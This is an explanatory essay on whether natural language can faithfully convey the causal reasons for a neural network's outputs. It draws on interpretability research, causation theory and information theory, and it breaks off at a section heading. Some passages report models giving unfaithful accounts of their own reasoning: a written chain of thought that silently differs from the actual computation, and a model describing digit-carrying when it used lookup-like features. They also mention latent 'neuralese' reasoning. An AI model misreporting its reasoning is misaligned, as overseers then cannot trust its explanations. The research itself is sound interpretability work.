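# Can natural language carry the causal reasons behind a neural network's output?

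## What the question asks

A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are set by training on examples, not by a programmer. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, take in and produce text, but the steps in between are arithmetic. People who act on the output often need to know why the network produced it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. The judge can use an explanation in sentences more easily than a page of decimals. Engineers, information theorists and philosophers disagree about whether sentences can convey the real reasons, and they do not always mean the same thing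 by "reasons" or "can".

### From text to output

Most large language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, which the model looks up when it receives that token. A prompt of ten tokens therefore becomes ten lists, one for each position in the text.

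The lists then go through a stack of layers. At each position the model keeps a running list, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as a short sum, which in words is:

new residual stream = old residual stream + attention term + feed-forward term

The attention term brings in information from elsewhere in the text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each of several "attention heads" assigns a weight to every position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of what those positions hold, and adds the result to the current list. The last position in a sentence can therefore hold information about the first word. The feed-forward term works within a single position. Its first half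 is a set of pattern detectors, and each detector that responds adds its own fixed list of numbers to the current list, scaled by how strongly it responded. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one position.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by one more table of numbers to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

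The model described in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, has 48 layers, 4,096 numbers in each activation, a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens and 250 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. It uses 15 billion of those parameters for each token. With one activation per layer, it computes about 197,000 numbers at each position, so a ten-token prompt requires nearly two million before the first word of the reply.

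Anyone who has the model's files can print every number. Because each layer only adds to the stream, they can even split a token's final score into the amounts that each attention head and each feed-forward block contributed directly, as Ferrando and colleagues show. But this breakdown is still far from what the judge wanted, because it doesn't show what each part of the network was responding to.

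Many models also write out their working before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a typical model writes that the squares sum to 169, that the third side is therefore 13, and that the sides add up to 30. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so this working can affect the answer. It also reads like an explanation of the answer, but text can affect an answer without explaining it. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which a model writes that the third side is 16 and a few lines later adds 13, without noting a correction. Following the written steps would have given 33. The model made the correction in its activations. Researchers call intermediate steps that never appear as words latent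 reasoning.

### What counts as a causal reason

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation suits networks unusually well. As described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, it holds that C causes E if and only if some possible intervention that changed C would also change E or the probability of E.

Here, an "intervention" means setting a variable from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so a falling needle predicts bad weather, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses "do" to mark a variable that has been set this way. The probability of a storm given a low reading is higher than the probability of a storm in general, but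 P(storm | do(low reading)) = P(storm).

Woodward's version sets four conditions for a proper intervention on C. It must completely replace whatever normally sets C. It must not affect E by a route that bypasses C, as when patients recover because they took a pill, even though the drug in it did nothing. It must not be caused by something that influences E by another path, and it must leave E's other causes unchanged.

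Doctors and economists go to great expense to get close to changing one factor while holding everything else fixed. Doing this with a neural network takes little effort, since an experimenter can pause the computation at some layer, overwrite a few chosen numbers, leave the rest unchanged and let the model continue. A causal reason for an output is a feature of the input or internal state that would change the output if an intervention changed it. The hard part is knowing which numbers to overwrite and what they represent.

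The same test determines what an explanation may omit. According to Woodward, a good explanation can be used to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An explanation of the electric field around a wire should include the wire's charge but can omit its colour, because repainting the wire doesn't change the field. A pattern in a network's activation may always accompany a certain output without affecting it, just as a falling barometer precedes a storm without causing it. A sentence that cites such a pattern as the reason for the output is false, however well the pattern predicts the output.

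### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete test of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin".

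The model could have produced that same word in two quite different ways. It might have got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training text.

Single neurons don't explain much, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second, easier-to-interpret network to imitate the feed-forward layers of the first. It uses 30 million "features", units that are mostly off and that often respond to one recognisable concept. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them, grouped related ones, and traced which groups activated which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital. Together, the Texas features and this group activated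 another group that pushes the model towards "Austin". There was also a more direct path to "Austin" that skipped the Texas features.

So far this was a hypothesis about the stand-in. To test it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model output the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model continued with something other than a capital. The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They went back to the Dallas prompt, turned the Texas features down and the California features on, and the model output "Sacramento".

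Here the reason fits in one sentence: the model output "Austin" because its internal state placed Dallas in Texas and the prompt asked for that state's capital. If this is right, replacing Texas with another state inside the model should change the capital it outputs, and removing the push towards capitals should produce some other kind of word. Both predictions held. The sentence leaves out much, including the shortcut, but what it claims is still true.

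Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the Dallas example as the best available standard for checking an explanation, with one reservation. The features belong to the stand-in model, while the effect of changing them appears in the real model. They think the check still has some independence, since a stand-in that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that then failed to appear. I think selection is a bigger concern. The Dallas example shows that a causal reason can fit in a sentence, but it doesn't show how often one does, because Lindsey and colleagues chose their published examples from the successes. They report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

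*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, gives a rough idea of how often swapping an internal concept changes the answer to two-step questions like this one. It uses a different method of locating concepts in the residual stream. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and swapping the internal "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such prompts, the swap made the matching new answer the top-ranked one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the other trials, the model may have reached its answer by another route, or the method may have captured only part of the concept.

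### Faithful, complete, plausible

A verbal explanation is an account, in ordinary language, of why the network gave an output, whether a person or a machine wrote it. It is faithful if its claims about what caused the output are true. It is complete if it includes everything that affected the output. It is merely plausible if it convinces people but its claims about the cause are false or unchecked.

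The Dallas sentence is faithful but incomplete. Barez and colleagues use "faithful" more strictly, requiring an explanation to cover all the causally important factors, though not every internal computation. Keeping faithfulness separate from completeness allows an account to be accurate but partial. There are formal answers to how complete it must be.

Readers can mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one because they can judge only plausibility by eye. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that "explains" a text classifier by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human opinion kept out of any test of faithfulness.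 The replacement is less settled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on a range of indirect measures, each with its own assumptions, and that the results can differ across tasks and models.

Sometimes the model itself gives the merely plausible account. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. As Barez and colleagues retell it, the model used something like a lookup table, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside other features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying. Barez and colleagues class this as a failure of completeness because the description omits the lookup. If the model did no carrying, the description also fails on faithfulness because it includes a cause that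 was not there.

### Three meanings of "can"

The addition example shows why the question in its usual form is too loose. Someone who asks it may want to know whether any text, however long, could state the causes of a network's output, whether a text short enough for a person to use could do so, or whether the model itself could produce that text.

The answers differ. If length doesn't matter, one could print all 250 billion parameters of a model like Solar Open 2 along with the rules of arithmetic, and the output would follow from the text, though one may doubt that a printout *states* a reason even if it contains one. Reading the parameters aloud at one a second would take close to eight thousand years, so a yes that allows texts of any length is of little use to the judge. For Dallas, a text short enough to use exists, but the researchers wrote it after much work with the stand-in and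 the swaps. For 36 + 59, a usable description also exists, but the model gave a different one when asked. That is evidence about the model's self-report. English could still express the usable description, and the mismatch does not show that the model could never have produced it.

The rival views also answer different versions of the question. The most optimistic view is that whatever a network computes is a definite procedure, and that language can describe any definite procedure, which is a claim about texts of unlimited length. An opposing argument from information theory is that sentences carry far fewer bits than activations do, so any text of readable length must omit most of the network's state. Philosophers of tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot put into words, argue that some knowledge cannot be stated at any length.

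Others think the problem is vocabulary. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers could then find an internal state, change it and record the effect without being able to say what the state meant. A more hopeful version of this view is that new words, or notations other than prose, would make these distinctions expressible. Machine learning researchers also disagree about whether latent reasoning, the computation a transformer does between input and output, divides into steps that a sentence could describe.

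## The view that language can describe any network

Some philosophers of language think there is no limit to what ordinary language can express. In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle stated this as the principle of expressibility: "whatever can be meant can be said". Searle conceded that a particular language may lack the words for something, but thought its speakers could add them. Jerrold Katz, a philosopher and linguist, defended the effability thesis, which holds that any natural language can express any proposition. On this view, speakers who can't find the words haven't used everything their language offers. The logician Alfred Tarski had already called everyday language universal in the 1930s, meaning that people can use it to say anything they can meaningfully say in any language. Tarski thought this universality also lets speakers build paradoxes such as "this sentence is false".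 A description of a network can avoid such paradoxes because it doesn't need sentences about their own truth.

The support for these theses is weak. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* (2024) grants that nobody can prove effability, but argues that a single counterexample would refute it and that all attempts to find one so far have failed. Those failures give effability little support, because anyone presenting a proposition that no language can express would have to express it. At most, someone could show that one language can express something another cannot, which only compares human languages with each other.

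Searle's principle is also less relevant to networks than it seems, because it concerns what a speaker means or, in the version Fraissler examines in a dissertation, what can be thought. Nobody means or thinks the 4,096 numbers in an activation. Katz's thesis does cover those numbers, since "the twelfth number is 0.37" is a proposition.

### Writing out every number

A more direct argument doesn't depend on these philosophers. People could write out any network in English, as in the Solar Open 2 example. This is possible because a network has a finite number of weights (the numbers it multiplies by), a computer stores each weight to a fixed precision, and English has a numeral for every value and a name for every arithmetic operation. If the model picks its tokens at random, the text also has to include the random draws.

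This argument is sound, but it settles very little. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a tiny transformer trained only to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. It has about 227,000 weights. Read aloud at one a second, they would take under three days, but someone who listened to them all would probably not notice that the network adds. A table of the answers to all 12,769 possible questions would be about an eighteenth as long as the list of weights.

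*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to make this complaint exact. It measures how well people understand part of a network by the amount of computation needed to check what that part does on every input. The baseline is running the part on every input, and an explanation that saves no computation over this counts as no understanding. By this measure, the full printout provides no understanding, because using it means doing all the sums.

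The optimist therefore needs a stronger claim, that networks which work well also have short, usable descriptions. The usual argument for this is based on generalisation. A network that learns from some of the possible inputs and then gets the rest right must have picked up some regularity in the task, because memorised answers alone wouldn't cover the new inputs. People can often describe a regularity briefly.

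### Addition on a circle

The addition network is the clearest case. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs. After about 1,400 passes through the examples, it had memorised them but still did badly on the other pairs. Thousands of passes later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a jump that researchers call grokking. The training included a penalty on large weights. Memorising some 3,800 answers took larger weights than following a rule, so the penalty pushed the network towards the rule. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never made the jump. The stronger claim therefore depends on how training goes, because the shortest explanation of a network stopped at pass 1,400 might well be the list of memorised answers.

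The rule places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so that each step of 1 covers 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees. This puts 50 at 70.1 degrees and 80 at 328.1 degrees. The two angles add up to 398.2 degrees, the same position as 38.2 degrees, where 17 lies. This is the right answer, since 50 + 80 = 130 and 130 − 113 = 17.

The network represents each position by two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. To add angles, it has to combine these coordinates, and school trigonometry gives the formulas. If w is the angle for one step, then:

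cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network looks up the cosines and sines of a and b when it receives the two numbers, and its attention and feed-forward layers compute the products. It then scores every candidate answer c with one more identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum, 1, when c is correct.

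One circle isn't enough, because an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 on the circle with steps of 35. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. When they removed the components for any one of the five step sizes from the output scores, the loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the right answers, rose sharply. When they kept only the components for all five, the loss fell by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward layer with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. They also found that a weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of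 the variance in all 1.4 million output scores. The account leaves out things that affect the scores, but most of them made the network slightly worse at its task.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same procedure with three or four circles each. The step sizes differed, so a description of one network wouldn't be exactly true of another.

### What later work corrected

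Such networks also learn procedures other than the clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. A transformer with normal attention behaved like the clock. When they fixed the attention weights so that the input no longer affected them, the network still placed the numbers on circles, but it computed the sum from the midpoint between the two input points. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is nearest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza, hence the paper's title.

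Unlike the clock, this method works less well when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint falls close to the centre, where all the lines cross. The pizza network got only 32.8% of the sums right with one circle, but 91.4% with three.

When Zhong and colleagues restricted the pizza network to a single circle, the clock formula still explained about 75% of the variance in its scores, compared with 99% for the pizza formula. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula might have accepted it and explained in words that the network adds angles. That explanation would have been plausible and given the right answer to every sum, but it would have been wrong about what caused the network's output.

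Yip and colleagues found that the researchers behind both accounts had described what went into the feed-forward layer and what came out, but had not explained how the layer turned one into the other. In pizza networks, the layer has to double an angle. They found that each neuron contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together, the rectangles approximate the whole area under the curve, and a standard integral shows that this area equals the wave the network needs. They used this to put limits on the layer's error without trying every input, and found the same pattern in another 150 networks.

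*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In this procedure, each circle narrows down the possible answers, and only the correct answer fits every circle. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) addresses why training finds these circles from a random start.

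On balance, this history supports the optimist's view. The first account was too general and left out a step, but researchers fixed it by describing more. None of them reported a part of the procedure that they could identify and test but couldn't put into words.

### Is a formula natural language?

Most of the explanation can easily be put into prose, though a sceptic could object that it is mathematics with English used only for the joining words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the network as mapping its inputs to rotations and then composing them. For someone with no trigonometry, one could say that the network arranges the numbers around five circles, in a different order on each. On every circle, it starts at the first number and turns by the angle of the second. Its answer is the number that best fits the resulting positions on all five circles.

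This is enough to answer some questions about what would happen if things were different, such as whether removing a circle would make near-misses more likely. It doesn't explain how a network that stores coordinates adds angles. The reader needs the words "cosine" and "sine" for that, but these are English words, and one can read each formula aloud as a sentence. Medieval algebraists wrote their equations in words because they had no symbols.

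So a formula can count as part of an explanation in ordinary language, as long as the reader knows the terms. A formula is easier to calculate with than the same content in spoken words. Few people could use the spoken version of the scoring formula to find that an answer wrong by 8 scores 0.998.

### Names for neurons

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a network that does one simple task, and they expected larger models to use more and bigger circuits. Nobody expects a page of formulas to cover everything a chatbot does, so optimists usually make a claim about a language model's parts. They say a short phrase can describe what most of the neurons in its feed-forward layers do.

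Until recently, the evidence was against this view. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that these explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons. The leading theory for why so few neurons could be explained well was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts on the same neurons.

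In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated jobs have a common history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

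Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the 90% figure. The figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before a rater ignores it, and on what the rater counts as one thing. For example, a neuron that detects the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which one rater might count as one thing and another as three.

People may also see meaning where there is none. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that common methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. A description of a neuron is therefore more credible if it makes correct predictions.

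Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper to the essay. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied, and a second model used only the description to predict the neuron's behaviour. It could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched a neuron off and put simulated activations in its place, which undid 73% of the repairable damage. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain real information about what the neurons do. Still, random text is an easy comparison, since almost any description of a Colorado neuron will separate passages about Colorado from random ones. The simulation result also covers only the neurons' strong activations, and the researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.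 In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asked for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, which are the cases in which people would most want an explanation.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in a Llama model pushes the output towards "John", whether John is the author of the fourth Gospel or the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The two inputs are unrelated, but "adds John" describes the neuron's effect in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The same neuron could still add different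 concepts in different contexts. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) uses neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A readable neuron may therefore capture only part of what the model represents about a subject.

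Older networks may be harder to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did. Cammarata's essay reports that later changes in network design made neurons clearer, so both results can be right.

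The larger difficulty is the number of neurons. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92% of the neuron activations they studied with only a 2.9% rise in loss. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 neurons per token. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim. But even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect five-word name, listing the names for a single token would take 1.4 million words, more than twice the length of *War and Peace*. The list would also leave out how the neurons affect each other. The Dallas example avoided this problem because the researchers could group the features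 and show that a few groups had most of the effect on the output. For verbal explanations, how often such grouping is possible matters more than what share of neurons has a name.

### Facts that no language could state

Some philosophers take seriously the possibility of ineffable facts, which no human language could express. Thomas Hofweber discusses an argument for such facts by analogy with simpler animals. An ant can't represent the fact that a bank has raised its interest rates, and it can't notice what it is missing. People may be in the same position relative to some other creature, or to the world as a whole.

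Hofweber doesn't accept the conclusion. He argues that when people talk about "every fact", they are generalising over what their own sentences can state, so there are no facts that language can't state. This depends on a disputed theory of what such talk means, and it won't persuade someone who thinks facts exist independently of language. The philosopher A. W. Moore holds that some human *knowledge* is ineffable because it doesn't represent the world as being any particular way, which is compatible with the view that language can express every truth.

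Another argument is that there are more real numbers than possible English sentences, so most real numbers have no English description of their own. This doesn't apply to networks running on digital computers, because they store numbers with finite precision. A 16-bit number, for example, has at most 65,536 possible values, and English can name them all.

The analogy with the ant is more worrying for what an activation *represents*. A model might use a distinction that people have no concept for, as Pierucci and colleagues suggest. English could still give the activation's exact numbers, the inputs that produce them and how changing them affects the output. If changing the activation changes the output, the activation is a causal reason in the sense used here, and a sentence that identifies it by its layer and its numbers can be faithful, though the judge would learn very little from it.

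## The view that language is too narrow a channel

People who argue that language is too narrow a channel accept that English could list every number in an activation. Their argument concerns only texts short enough to read, whose small capacity can be calculated using information theory.

### Bits and channels

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured information by how much uncertainty a message removes. The uncertainty beforehand is called entropy. If message x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is:

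H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the coin lands heads nine times out of ten, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to predict. N equally likely messages have an entropy of log₂ N, the maximum for N messages.

A channel turns an input X into an output Y, sometimes with errors. The mutual information between the two is the amount by which seeing Y reduces the uncertainty about X, and the channel capacity is the largest value it can take for any choice of input probabilities:

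I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

C = max I(X; Y)

Shannon proved that a sender can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below C, but not at a rate above it.

The data-processing inequality also limits what an explanation can contain. If Y depends on X, and Z is computed from Y alone, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information. Sharpening a blurred photograph can make a number plate easier to read, but it can't recover a digit that the camera failed to record. Likewise, an explanation written from an activation alone can't contain more information about the prompt than the activation did.

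### One token against one activation

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits. An activation of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, occupies 65,536 bits, so it would take about 3,950 tokens to carry the same number of bits.

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a smaller activation of 2,560 numbers, which holds 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as many as the about 15 bits in a token. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quotes a similar passage from the forecasting scenario AI 2027 ("neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that a model passes to itself as activations). Both treat the gap as a reason for models to do more latent reasoning, but the gap seems to count equally against explanations in words.

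By this count, a 500-token explanation, about a page, can carry at most 8,300 bits, or an eighth of the space one activation takes up. Only gibberish would reach that limit, because every token would have to be equally likely at every point. Fluent English carries less because it is more predictable, like the biased coin. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Measurements in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) imply roughly 3.1 bits per token when Llama-3.1-8B predicts passages from books. At that rate, the page carries about 1,550 bits, or 2.4% of the space one activation takes up.

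People also take in language slowly. Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency* (2019) and found that speakers convey about 39 bits per second on average. The estimate uses only the preceding syllable to predict the next one, so a listener who also uses the topic to predict words probably receives less new information. Brysbaert's *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019) puts silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. Solar Open 2 computes 48 activations for every token, and conveying the 65,536 bits in one of them would take 28 minutes of speech at Coupé's rate, or more than an hour of reading at 3.1 bits per token.

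### Storage is not content

The weak point in this argument is the figure of 65,536 bits, which is the number of bits used to store an activation. An activation would have that much entropy only if every possible pattern of its bits were equally likely.

The weights and the input text together determine the activation, apart from small rounding differences between runs. For someone who has the model, H(activation | text) = 0, so the activation can't have more entropy than the text. A ten-token prompt carries at most 166 bits, so the activation at its last position also carries at most 166 bits, even though it takes up 65,536 bits of storage. Filling that space would take at least 3,950 tokens of random input, or about 21,000 tokens of ordinary prose. Random sampling doesn't change this, because the words the model has already written count as input.

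Given the model's weights, the prompt determines the activation, so a text that specifies the activation always exists. But the prompt doesn't explain the output. A judge who asks why a model expects a defendant to reoffend learns nothing from receiving the defendant's file again. The file contains enough information to determine the activation, so the narrowness of language can't be the problem. The judge lacks the weights needed to compute the activation from the file, and couldn't do the computation by hand anyway.

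How many bits a message needs depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who understands how the model handles state capitals needs only the word "Texas" to predict its answer to the Dallas prompt, and picking one state out of 50 takes at most about 5.6 bits. Someone who knows nothing about the model first needs a general account of it. That account is much longer, but the reader has to learn it only once and can then use it for many outputs.

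### Getting the text back

The text determines the activation, but some of the information in the text might be lost along the way. This would happen if many prompts led to the same activation. Researchers have studied this mainly because of privacy, since companies store such vectors (lists of numbers) assuming that nobody can read them.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at the last position. Their proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the weights. Because a transformer is made up of smooth functions, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that has no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. Some choice of weights separates the two prompts, which rules out the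 first case. Random starting weights fall outside the zero-volume set with probability 1, and training doesn't move them onto it. The researchers also compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, on six models and found no two with the same activation.

The proof treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. If each number is stored in 16 bits, there are 2^65,536 possible activations, and the number of possible prompts exceeds this once prompts reach about 3,950 tokens. Some long prompts must therefore share an activation, although anyone is unlikely to find such a pair by chance.

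Nikolaou and colleagues also built a procedure that recovers the prompt. It tries tokens for the first position until the computed activation matches the real one, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts in 28 seconds on average. The procedure needs the activations at every position. The activation at the last position alone identifies the prompt in principle, but they left open how to recover the prompt from it efficiently. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search on GPT-2's last layer and recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly.

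Researchers have been recovering text from single vectors for longer with embeddings, which summarise a whole text for search engines. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to guess the text, then repeatedly embed its guess, compare the result with the target embedding and correct the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted the method to newer commercial embeddings and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. The best rates of exact recovery were 47.4% for questions and instructions about health and 24.5% for general ones. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and used different texts, so their lower figures don't show that newer embeddings reveal less.

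Single activations inside a language model are harder to read, because training has only pushed them to help predict the next token. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) reports on decoders trained to rebuild a text from a Llama model's last activation. The decoders got 35% of the tokens right for 16-token texts but only 5% for 512-token texts, hardly better than the 4.7% that a decoder got from a small untrained network. When Badger instead trained networks to store text in one vector, at least 95% of the tokens were correct for 256-token texts.

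These results are compatible with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues. Two prompts can produce activations that differ only in the sixth decimal place, which keeps the prompts distinct even if no decoder trained with a practical amount of compute can learn to tell them apart. Badger's compute limit was about 24 hours on one high-end chip. For explanations, the amount of information a practical decoder can recover matters more than the theoretical amount, because a difference that no such decoder can find is unlikely to help a person.

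Kuratov and colleagues measured how much text a single vector can be made to carry. They froze a language model, put one vector in front of its input, and adjusted the vector's numbers until the model reproduced a chosen text. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from one vector with 99% accuracy. The maximum was the same for old books and for fan fiction published after the model's training, so the model wasn't simply reciting memorised passages. For random words, which the model can't predict, the maximum fell to 792 tokens. The vector supplied about 4,900 bits of information for book passages and 4,500 for random words, both around 7% of the 65,536 bits used to store it.

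The researchers built these vectors for the purpose and fed them in at the input, so ordinary activations may carry much less information that a model can use. Other ways of reading a vector might extract more. Still, even this heavily loaded vector held about 1,200 words, which a person can read in five minutes.

### The price of an approximation

An explanation doesn't need to reproduce an activation exactly. The rate–distortion function gives the fewest bits that will describe something to within a chosen average error D:

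R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all descriptions X̂ of X with an average error of at most D

For a number that follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance σ², and with error measured as squared distance, the formula is:

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

Suppose an activation consists of 4,096 independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, and a description should preserve 70% of the variance. This share is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), a common score for systems that translate activations into English and back. The error D is then 0.3σ², so each number needs ½ log₂(1/0.3), or about 0.87 bits, and the whole activation needs about 3,560 bits. That is about a twentieth of the storage the activation occupies, but more than twice the information in a page of fluent English.

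By the same formula, an ideal code would preserve 41% of the variance if the page carried 1,550 bits, and 94% if it carried the 8,300 bits that 500 tokens could hold in theory. So a channel with an eighth of the activation's storage can convey nearly all of its variance, because the last few decimal places take up a lot of space and contribute very little to the variance.

These assumptions are also the worst case. For a given variance, no distribution needs more bits than a Gaussian, and correlation between the numbers reduces the requirement further. In an invented example, 100 directions in the activation account for 80% of the variance, and the other 3,996 account for 20%. Leaving those 3,996 out of the description uses up two thirds of the permitted error. Each of the 100 main directions then needs 1.5 bits to meet the target, for a total of 150 bits, or about 50 tokens of ordinary prose.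 The entropy of a short prompt may set an even lower limit.

English won't reach these minimums. Codes that come close to R(D) encode many items together, in a format that sender and receiver agreed on in advance, while an English explanation also has to make sense to a reader. The calculation therefore counters the claim that good descriptions are impossible, but it doesn't show that they exist.

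### What counts as an error

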